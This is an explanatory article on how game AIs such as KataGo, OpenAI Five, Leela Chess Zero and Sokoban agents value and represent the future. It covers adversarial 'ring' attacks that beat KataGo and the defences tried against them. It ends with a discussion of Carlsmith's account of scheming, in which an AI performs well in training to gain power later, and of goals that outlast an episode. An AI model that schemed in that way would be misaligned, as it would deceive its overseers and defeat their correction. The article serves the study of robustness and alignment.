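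According to the document, these less noisy targets seem to make the main forecast slightly more accurate, though KataGo's developers have not tested this carefully. They think the targets matter more for training the network to predict how far its short-term forecast will differ from the search's evaluations a few turns later. This estimated error is low in calm positions and rises when a fight breaks out, and KataGo's search gives less weight to evaluations with a high estimated error. But the estimate can't reveal a mistake that the search makes too, because the error is measured against the search's later evaluations.

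### Why an engine gives away points when it is ahead

Go players noticed that strong engines, when winning, often make moves that seem wasteful. The engines do this because the value network's training target treats a win by half a point the same as a win by fifty.

Suppose an engine has a 95% chance of winning by about 20 points if it defends a large area, and a 98% chance of winning by 2 points if it gives up part of that area to settle the last dangerous fight. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, the values are 0.90 and 0.96, so the engine chooses the second option and gives up 18 points. If several moves all win with a probability of over 99.9%, their values are so close that errors in the network may decide which one the engine plays. An engine that is behind gains nothing by losing by less, and may try risky moves that make the loss bigger.

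KataGo's developer added a reward for points that is smaller than the reward for winning. lightvector's forum post *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?* describes what the engine maximises as the sum of a win-loss utility and a score utility. This favours the larger of two equally safe wins, but does not necessarily favour risking a win for more points.

Programs with a different target can also disregard points. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a program trained to save a threatened group from capture. In one problem, the program had no incentive to secure more territory, so it saved the group with a move that a famous problem book lists as a failure because it leaves a smaller territory.

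### AlphaGo's forecast in game 4

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In the game it lost, it answered Lee's unexpected move 78 with a serious mistake. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and then "dived on move 87". The forecast therefore took eight moves to reflect the mistake.

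Lee's move may not have been sound. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond, a professional who reviewed the game in detail, was convinced it didn't work. If he is right, AlphaGo could have answered it, and a high forecast when Lee played it was defensible. The errors were in AlphaGo's search for a reply and its evaluation of the positions that followed. The right answer may have been too deep in the tree, or the value network may have been trained on too few similar positions. The published forecasts don't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true, since a search has to go deeper when the network misjudges the positions along the way.

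### KataGo against perfect play

One loss is weak evidence of how often a value network is wrong. Measuring this requires positions whose true result is known, such as some Go endgames. Near the end of a game, safe stones can divide the board into small separate areas. A solver can analyse each area exactly and combine the results, even when the full solution is more than 60 moves long.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 endgame problems in which White moves first and can win by half a point. They also used modified versions of the problems from earlier research, which separate the areas more clearly, and generated more positions by having the solver play out some of the games perfectly.

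| Positions | Number | Correct moves without search | Correct moves with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Smaller versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A visit is one pass of the search through a position, so more visits mean more search before a move. The last two sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have several winning moves. When KataGo, using 500 visits per move, had to play on against the solver, it kept the win in 90.8% of the positions from perfect games. That is lower than its 98.3% for single moves, presumably because it had to avoid mistakes until the end of the game.

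KataGo's success rate first rose and then fell as Husna and Müller increased the search to 102,400 visits. In one problem, the search never rated any move above a 40% chance of winning, although one of them wins, and it eventually spent almost all its visits on a losing move. In another, KataGo found a winning move after a short search but switched to a losing one after a longer search. Here the forecasts for winning and losing moves were nearly the same, so averaging them could not reliably distinguish the moves.

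In the life-and-death problems that Shih and colleagues studied, by contrast, search corrected some extreme errors by the network. In one problem, the network valued the losing side's position at 0.99 after the first move, and search lowered this to −0.95. The misjudged positions contained rare tactics in which a player deliberately lets the opponent capture some stones, then captures stones in return. Shih and colleagues suspect that the network had seen too few examples of these tactics. Their small, specialised network is not comparable to KataGo's. Their search also had an advantage over KataGo's because it could often continue until a group was provably safe or dead, which made a forecast unnecessary. KataGo's searches in long endgames mostly stop earlier and depend on the network's judgement.

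Husna and Müller also ran a stricter test, which checked whether KataGo finds the locally strongest move, meaning one at least as good locally as every alternative. In 345 positions from the easiest set, KataGo with 100 visits always found a move that kept the best result, but it found the locally strongest one only 74% of the time. They conclude that KataGo seems to focus on finding any win rather than on small differences between moves. A move can fail this test without losing any points, but the result is consistent with training mainly on who won.

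### Beating KataGo with a ring of stones

Endgame puzzles test positions that a human chose for their difficulty. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, instead trained a program to find positions that KataGo misjudges. The program, called an adversary, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it predicted replies by querying KataGo's network, without access to the network's parameters.

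Their first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, while the adversary was ahead on points. When they blocked that trick with a simple rule and repeated the training, a second adversary found a more serious weakness. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring in time, and the adversary captures it, which usually decides the game.

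| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It doesn't play Go well in general, and human amateurs beat it.

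For most of each of these games, KataGo forecast a better than 99% chance of winning. The forecast then collapsed, often only one move before the adversary captured the ring. In the games KataGo lost, the average forecast error began to fall earlier and came close to its normal level about 40 to 50 moves before the end. In some games the forecast swung back and forth before it settled on a loss. The adversary's forecasts were less confident and changed more slowly.

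KataGo's network probably evaluates the ring as safe, so the search gives few visits to the moves that would threaten or rescue it. Limited search depth is a less likely explanation, because a search with thousands of visits can easily reach a capture one move away and the few moves before it.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error inside the network. They compared its activations, the numbers it computes internally, on two positions that differed by one stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. A later version of KataGo, trained on ring positions, differed from the original in mostly the same channels. This links those channels to the error but doesn't show what they compute. Researchers have since studied that question more closely in chess networks.

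Other engines share the weakness, and humans can exploit it too. Without any retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong engines. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, with no computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to win. Other players have since beaten several more engines this way.

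Millions of games of self-play could leave this weakness because both sides use the same network. If the network rates a ring as safe, neither side has much reason to attack it, so the ring usually survives and the result appears to confirm the rating. KataGo's 99% forecast may well have been accurate for games against itself, but the adversary played differently.

### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning against the new networks, except when KataGo searched very little. But after further training against one of these networks, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

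Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large groups.

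| Defended engine | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

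Some of the attacks worked poorly against deeper search. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The long ring attack won 4% at 4,096 visits. Defended engines were also generally harder to attack than the original. But no engine withstood a fresh attack, and most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring.

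Tseng and colleagues estimate that the vision transformer plays at the level of top humans when it searches deeply, so it had learned Go well from self-play. Yet at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of its games against the original adversary, which had never trained against it, so convolutional networks can't fully explain the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses gives a program little reason to explore. They suggest that training against a varied population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, might help.

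In the "gift" attack, which didn't involve rings, the adversary set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because of the rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network received an input that marked the forbidden moves. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum version of *Beyond the Board* suggested that newer attacks like this one exploit a limited horizon by delaying the collapse beyond what the network can foresee. Deeper search weakens the gift attack more than it weakens the best ring attacks, so this explanation fits the gift attack better.

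In the nine-round experiment, each defender learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, given a little search. Training the defenders took only an eighteenth of the computing power used to train the adversaries. But the next adversary could win by changing only the ring's size, its location or the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a human. KataGo had learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule that a ring needs liberties like any other group. With more computing power for attacks, training might eventually cover enough variations. KataGo's training has continued, and in April 2026 its training site announced a very strong large model that is newer than the networks in these tests.

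### When the opponent chooses the position

A value network with low error on test games is usually right about positions like those it trained on. That is enough to guide a search to superhuman play against opponents who play broadly as expected. Average error is a much poorer guide to the worst case. If a network confidently predicts a win in a lost position once in every 10,000 positions, its mean squared error rises by at most 0.0004. This is too small to notice next to AlphaGo's test error of 0.234. Such a mistake would rarely lose the network a game against an ordinary opponent, but an opponent who can bring about such a position in every game will win nearly all of them.

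The engine's confidence doesn't rule out an error, because it comes from the same training. More test games of the same kind don't rule one out either, because the positions the network misjudges are just as rare in them. Researchers found the errors in this section by using a solver that gave the right answer or an opponent trained to win by any means. The same kinds of test are worth applying to the learned critics used to train language models. Search can compensate for a bad forecast when it reaches positions that the network judges correctly, as it did in the life-and-death problems, but in KataGo's ring games it often reached them one move too late.

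## What did these agents' networks represent about the future?

A value function outputs a single number, which a network can compute from very different information. Suppose OpenAI Five estimates an 80% chance of winning in two positions. In the first, the estimate is high because its heroes are currently richer than the enemy's, and the richer team usually wins. In the second, the teams are equally rich, but the network represents that three enemy heroes are walking into an ambush and that the enemy will lose a tower soon afterwards. Only the second estimate depends on predicting a particular course of events.

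Researchers have two main ways to find out what information a network contains. They can train a probe, a small network, to predict a chosen fact from the larger network's internal state. They can also intervene by changing the internal state and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. OpenAI's researchers used probes on OpenAI Five. Researchers later used interventions on smaller networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban.

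### Forecasting the winner

OpenAI Five's win probability came from a small network that read the LSTM's state and learned mostly from its own later predictions. Berner and colleagues let this network's errors adjust the LSTM with a very small weight, so training slightly favoured LSTM states from which the winner was easy to predict. Their other probes did not affect the LSTM.

In the first game against the world champions, OG, the forecast dropped after about five minutes, when the agent unexpectedly lost three heroes in quick succession. At about 18 minutes, the agent killed three of OG's heroes in a row and gathered its own in the middle of the map, and the forecast rose to 95%. Both changes followed events that shifted the balance of the game, so a forecast that only tracked who was ahead would have moved the same way.

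Berner and colleagues then replayed this game to successive versions of Rerun, the agent they had trained separately from scratch. Version 5,000, which was still weak, already predicted roughly which situations led to a win. As Rerun trained further, its forecasts approached those of the agent that had actually played. This agreement suggests that the forecasts reflect real features of the game rather than accidents of one training run. It is weaker evidence that the forecasts were accurate, since both agents learned from self-play with nearly the same rewards and could make the same errors, as several Go engines did.

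OpenAI Five trained with random line-ups and never learned to pick its own heroes, so the researchers also used its predicted chance of winning to choose them. With 17 heroes, there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five, few enough for the researchers to record the agent's forecast in the first few frames of every match-up. A program then picked the hero with the best forecast, assuming that the opponent would reply with the best choices available. In the first game against OG, the humans' first pick raised the agent's forecast from 52.8% to 65.1%. Their next two picks raised it further, while the program rated their last two as the best available.

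These forecasts concern a result that may be 45 minutes away, but the network can make them without predicting the events in between or planning how to reach that result. At the start, matches differ mainly in which heroes are playing, and the network can learn how often each combination wins.

The forecasts also describe games between copies of the agent. The agent gave a low value to Earthshaker, a hero that human players rate more highly, because it had trouble with the geometry of one of that hero's abilities. The low value was accurate for training games, but a human who could use the ability well would do better with the hero than the forecast implied.

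Forecasts may also have failed when Rerun began to use the Divine Rapier, an item that can change hands when its owner dies. Rerun's skill and total reward both fell, and Berner and colleagues suspect that rewards had become too erratic for the value function to predict. Comparing the function's forecasts with the rewards that followed, with and without the Rapier, would test this directly.

### Predicting the next tower

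Raiman and colleagues looked for more specific information. OpenAI Five had no explicit routines such as "attack the top tower", but they reasoned that if the agent had plans, the LSTM's memory should contain them, because it was one of the few things that could keep the agent's actions consistent over long stretches.

Researchers trained probes on the state of OpenAI Five's LSTM to predict a hero's future gold, kills and deaths, the places it would reach, the enemy buildings it would help destroy and the buildings its own team would lose. Another probe predicted how a hero's wealth would rank within its team at the end of the game. Hand-written rules used the predicted ranking to decide which heroes should buy items for the whole team, a job that human teams give to their poorest members.

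For a milestone such as the fall of a tower, the training label at step t is

yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is 1 if the milestone occurs on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The label is therefore 1 just before the tower falls and shrinks by a factor of γ for every step further back. For rewards such as those for kills, which can occur repeatedly, the labels add up:

yₜ = γyₜ₊₁ + xₜ.

As with the win forecast, the training label uses the probe's own prediction at the end of a segment to account for later events. For example, suppose a tower falls 60 seconds after the start of a 34-second segment. The probes used γ = 1 − 1/900, a discount horizon of 120 seconds, so a perfect probe would output e^(−26/120) = 0.81 at the end of the segment. Discounting this over the segment's 34 seconds gives a label of 0.61 at the start, the same as if the segment had covered the full 60 seconds.

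Raiman and colleagues tested the probes on 1,000 games of self-play. They counted a prediction as a "yes" if it exceeded a threshold chosen using 4,000 other games. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls with both missed events and false alarms. Predictions of the agent's own objectives were best at version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the end of training, at version 56,000. Probes on later versions also tended to make their first correct prediction earlier.

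"Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five" reports evidence that the agents planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one of the games against OG, the probes predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then the probes also predicted attacks on towers inside the enemy base, which began 29 seconds later. In the other game, they predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. When the team reached it 27 seconds later, the probes also predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero arrived to defend that second tower, and the probes stopped predicting the attack.

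The two-minute discount limits what such probes can detect. An event that is certain to happen has a label of 0.78 when it is 30 seconds away, 0.47 at 90 seconds, 0.08 at five minutes and 0.001 at 14 minutes. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms will usually miss the more distant events, even if the LSTM represents them perfectly. The output also combines how soon an event will happen with how likely it is. A tower with a 50% chance of falling in 90 seconds gets 0.24, and so does a tower that is certain to fall in just under three minutes.

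### A plan, or a good guess?

Berner and colleagues ask whether their agent plans to attack a tower or just deals as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. The probes don't fully answer this question. A spectator who sees five heroes walking towards a tower can predict an attack without knowing their plans. The LSTM receives the heroes' positions, so a probe may also be predicting attacks from those positions rather than from a plan.

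The LSTM's state contains information about which of the agent's own buildings the enemy is going to destroy. The agent clearly doesn't plan to lose them, so this information is a forecast. The information about the agent's own attacks could also be a forecast rather than a plan.

Changes in the predictions are just as ambiguous. In the first game against OG, two heroes attacked a tower and the probes' output for both rose. When the human players' heroes chased them away, the output fell to zero, and computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower half a minute later. The agent may have dropped a plan, or the probes' output may have reflected the fact that fleeing heroes rarely destroy towers.

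Raiman and colleagues do not report a comparison with the same probes trained directly on the game's observations. If those probes had done much worse, it would have shown that the LSTM had computed something about the future that is hard to read from the current situation. They also did not change the LSTM's state to see whether the heroes would go somewhere else.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, propose a stricter standard. They say a network has a causally represented plan if a simple probe can read a sequence of future actions from it and if changing the network's state changes those actions accordingly. They distinguish this from search, in which a network generates several plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best. The OpenAI Five probe results meet the first condition for a plan, at least over short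 periods. The chess and Sokoban studies tested both conditions.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. It normally combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off the search and studied only the network's choice of move. Earlier studies had examined AlphaZero's internal representations, but Jenner and colleagues say those studies did not specifically analyse look-ahead.

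Leela's network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change what it has stored about a single square. Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that had one winning move and that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. They count each player's turn as one move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

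For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela chose a different move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If this made Leela less likely to choose the right move, the original activations for that square had held information the network needed.

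The square where a piece would land on the third move was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most important one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

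They also found part of the mechanism. An attention head is a component that passes information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often passed it from the third move's destination to the first move's. Blocking this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Blocking all of the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A simple probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

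This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, though it comes from puzzles chosen because they seem to require look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the others. Leela's training also encouraged look-ahead unusually directly, because it taught the network to imitate the results of a search.

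Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's square mattered in most types of puzzle, though how much depended on the pattern of moves and captures. For the seventh move, which is the player's fourth after three replies from the opponent, a probe's accuracy was low but better than on a random network. Cruz thinks this is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

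In 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. The network therefore seems to represent more than one possible future, but Cruz cannot say for certain whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

A network can represent the right future and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, Leela would have chosen the correct move at an intermediate layer but finally chose a different one. From these "forgotten" puzzles, they selected 8,648 in which Leela gave its own later winning moves a probability of over 50% once the correct first move had been played for it.

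Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. In 97% of cases, Leela's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move Leela chose. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network's last layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activations to weaken this tendency, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

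A preference for safe moves is presumably right in most positions, which would explain why training produced it. For OpenAI Five, the result means that even a probe that correctly read a plan might not predict the agent's next action, because habits that usually work would also influence what the agent did.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so the order of moves matters, and pushing a box into a corner may make the puzzle unsolvable. Several groups have studied DRC, a recurrent network that plays the game without built-in search or a model of the rules. It passes its internal state through three layers three times before each action. Like OpenAI Five, it learned by ordinary reinforcement learning.

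Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They used probes to predict from the agent's network, for each square of the maze, whether and in which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the maze. The OpenAI Five study did not make this comparison.

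When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the routes they read from its state predicted its later actions more accurately. In some levels, the agent's first route for a box was blocked, and it replaced that route with a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans.

To test whether the agent acted on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probes' vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test the agent's own route and 200 to test the route of a box. For comparison, they also tested vectors from random probes.

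| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | With random vectors | Box takes the long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These were simple, specially built levels. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC and tested it on difficult benchmark levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing the predicted direction of a box made the agent push it that way 49.3% of the time on average. Some of these pushes would have left the box stuck, and the agent tended not to make them. The rate was 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked.

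A probe for the agent's own movements gave a very different result. It predicted them fairly well, with an F1 score of 72%, but changing the prediction altered the agent's action only 7% of the time. Without that intervention, a researcher could easily have concluded that the probe had found the agent's plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later explained that the information about the agent's own path affects its actions only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

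The later paper also describes how the network builds its plans. Each layer's state consists of 32 channels, each with one number for every square. In 59 of the 96 channels across all layers, a high number on a square roughly represents a plan to move in a particular direction from there. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

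The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, leaving room for another path. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Some channels store moves more than ten steps away, so the network can keep a later push in memory while another box passes through the same square.

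It is still unclear whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues compare it to a search from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigns values to complete plans and picks the highest, though they have low confidence in this conclusion. Spreading and suppressing paths fits both observations, since this mechanism can reject a bad route without scoring any route. Changing the plan changes where the boxes go, so it is hard to describe the plan as only a correlation.

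### Fourteen minutes of horizon, ninety seconds of plans

OpenAI Five's final discount horizon was 14 minutes, more than nine times as long as the most distant plans that Raiman and colleagues report. This gap has several possible explanations, so it doesn't show that most of the horizon was wasted.

The probes used a two-minute discount, so they would probably find little beyond a few minutes in any agent. The figure of 90 seconds is therefore a lower bound on how far ahead the LSTM represented the future.

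The comparison may also use the wrong horizon. The agent that Raiman and colleagues followed through training has the same version numbers, 0 to 56,000, that Berner and colleagues give for Rerun in their replay of the OG game. If it was Rerun, its horizon was three minutes until about version 23,000 and then rose to only six. In that case, predictions of the agent's own objectives would have peaked before its horizon began to lengthen. The examples from the matches against OG presumably come from the agent with the 14-minute horizon, but they are only a few selected moments.

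The game also limits prediction. Which tower a team attacks in five minutes depends on fights that haven't happened yet and on opponents it often can't see. A good player might know that the team should collect gold now and attack later, but not know where the attack will be. A probe that predicts which buildings the team will attack would not detect this knowledge, even though it could strongly affect the agent's choices.

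An agent can benefit from a long horizon without making a long plan. The value function can assign a high value to a strong position without representing what will happen next, so the agent can learn to collect gold when it is behind and attack when it is ahead, making a new decision every few seconds. The shaped rewards make this easier because they reward the agent for each tower it destroys along the way. The 2.1-second limit on tracing errors back through the LSTM may also have favoured this approach, by giving the network little direct incentive to store long plans.

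A network can also represent events beyond its agent's discount horizon. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a Sokoban agent with γ = 0.97, a horizon of about 33 steps, yet their probe read box movements 50 steps ahead, where a reward has 22% of the weight of an immediate one. In Sokoban nothing is hidden and nothing happens by chance, so a plan made at the start can remain valid until the end. How far ahead a network represents events seems to depend at least as much on how predictable the task is as on the discount factor.

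Two experiments on an agent like OpenAI Five would help separate these explanations. Researchers could train probes with a much longer discount horizon on copies of the agent trained at different horizons, and compare these probes with ones trained only on the game's observations. They could also change the LSTM's state so that a probe predicts an attack on a different tower, and check whether the heroes go there.

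## Did long horizons give these agents goals that reach past the end of a game?

OpenAI Five's training gave weight to rewards 14 minutes away, and researchers could use probes to predict some of the near future from its memory. Neither fact shows that the agent wanted those future events, or that a longer horizon would have made it want more distant ones. Claims about how training weighted rewards, what the agent's memory held about the future, and what the agent wanted are separate, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

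Training rewarded OpenAI Five and AlphaStar for effects that came many minutes after an action. It is less clear how many of those effects the agents represented, because the probes on OpenAI Five covered only about the next 90 seconds, and their results could have reflected either a plan or a forecast.

It is even less clear whether the agents had goals about distant effects. Here, an agent has a goal if it keeps steering towards an outcome when circumstances change, including in ways it never met in training. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might feign good motives during training, Carlsmith (2023) considers AlphaStar plausibly goal-directed to some extent, because its play adapts to varied situations in ways that reliably lead to wins. He also calls it brittle. KataGo's failure to defend its rings of stones is an example of such brittleness.

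Even an agent with a robust goal might care only about the current game. A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the game ends, and a long horizon within the game doesn't imply one.

### Nothing after the last move counts

At most steps of a game, the learning algorithm compares one forecast with the next. At the last step, T, there is no next forecast, so the TD error is simply

δ_T = r_T − V(s_T).

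If the training code instead added the forecast for the opening of the next game, the agent would get credit for any action that led to a favourable opening. The designers of these agents ended the return at the end of each game, so the agents got no such credit.

AlphaStar's return stops at the end of each match, even though its discount factor is 1. If the return included later matches, it could grow without limit, and the value function would no longer predict a single result between −1 and +1. For OpenAI Five, one minute before the end of a game, 93% of the weight in a 14-minute horizon falls after the end, where every reward is zero.

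The agents also had almost no way to affect later games. Gold, units and buildings disappear when a match ends, and AlphaStar's policy receives only observations from the current match. An agent that wanted to win only the current game would therefore play in nearly the same way as one that wanted to win as many games as possible. The second agent might prefer quick wins because they leave time for more games, but an agent trained with a discount also prefers quick wins. The matches are therefore no evidence that long horizons produce beyond-episode goals, and only weak evidence that they don't, because the agents never had to choose between the current game and later ones.

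### What training optimised, and what the agent pursued

The 128 parameters that weakened OpenAI Five help to show what its training was optimising. For a short time, OpenAI picked the team-spirit setting at random from four values in each training game, and showed the agent the choice using a separate set of 128 learned numbers for each value. The team dropped the idea but couldn't easily remove parameters from the network, so they left one of the sets connected as a constant input. Berner and colleagues found that setting these numbers to zero improved the agent, but moving them in random directions always made it worse.

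Their explanation is that training missed the improvement because the shaped reward hardly changed. This is plausible because the reward for winning is small. With 5 points for a win and −5 for a loss, winning 55% of games instead of 50% adds an average of 0.5 points per game. A hero gets the same reward for gaining 83 gold at the start of a game, so a small loss of reward elsewhere could cancel the improvement.

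If this explanation is right, training followed the shaped reward even where it diverged from the designers' goal of winning. The algorithm had no signal to reinforce a change that won more games without earning more reward. The same applies even more strongly to events after the game, which earned no reward at all.

It is less reassuring that game-losing parameter values survived because they barely reduced reward. Carlsmith calls the room that training leaves for suboptimal behaviour "slack". A beyond-episode goal that never changed how an agent played in training would not reduce reward at all, so there would be no direct training pressure to remove it.

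The finding also doesn't show what the agent itself was pursuing, which can differ from both the reward and the designers' aim. One form of this is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far right, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not determine which goal the agent learned.

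The goals "win this game" and "win as many games as possible" are just as hard to tell apart in training. But the CoinRun agent's mistaken goal still lay within the level. The experiment shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal, which makes it conceivable that an agent could learn one that extends past the end of a game, but it doesn't show that this happens.

### How a goal might outgrow its episode

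Carlsmith is concerned about scheming, which he defines as performing well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. A schemer must understand that it is in training, have a goal that extends beyond the episode, and expect good performance to serve that goal. Whether a goal extends beyond the episode depends on what counts as an episode.

Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is whatever unit the designers find natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. It can't be longer than the training run, since later events can't affect the updates. OpenAI Five's main run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, so its incentivized episode could be at most just under ten months, but because the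 reward covered only one game at a time, it was a single game.

OpenAI Five is hard to classify under this definition. The update for an action used at most 34 seconds of observed play, and a trained critic's forecast supplied the rest. Carlsmith deliberately excludes sensitivity to the future that rests on predictions. On a strict reading, OpenAI Five's incentivized episode might be only half a minute long, although the agent learned to act for effects minutes later. On a looser reading, the episode is the whole game, because later results trained the forecast, which then influenced the policy. Carlsmith notes that predictions could let designers train a long-horizon agent on short episodes. A trained critic supplies such predictions, so it matters how far ahead its training targets reach.

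To show how a goal could extend beyond the incentivized episode, he imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within those ten minutes or coins over all time. Both goals earn the same reward if the model never gets a chance to give up coins now for more coins later. He compares this with human evolution, which could not select for effects a trillion years away but still produced some people who care about them.

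One argument for expecting such goals is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model that has learned the goal of solving a maths problem may still have that goal after its five minutes are up. Even if a model learns a time limit, the limit may not match the episode. Carlsmith points out that a model might measure time in simulated steps or words produced, which may not correspond to calendar time. OpenAI Five's training games ran at about half speed, so a minute of game time took about two minutes of real time.

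Another argument is that a model could start with a jumble of habits and impulses and later settle on a long-term goal when it reflects on what it "really" wants. Carlsmith finds a similar step in the analyses of Nate Soares and Holden Karnofsky, two writers on AI risk. He doubts that it is safe to assume, because many people do demanding work without systematising their values, and reflective people often still choose short-term goals.

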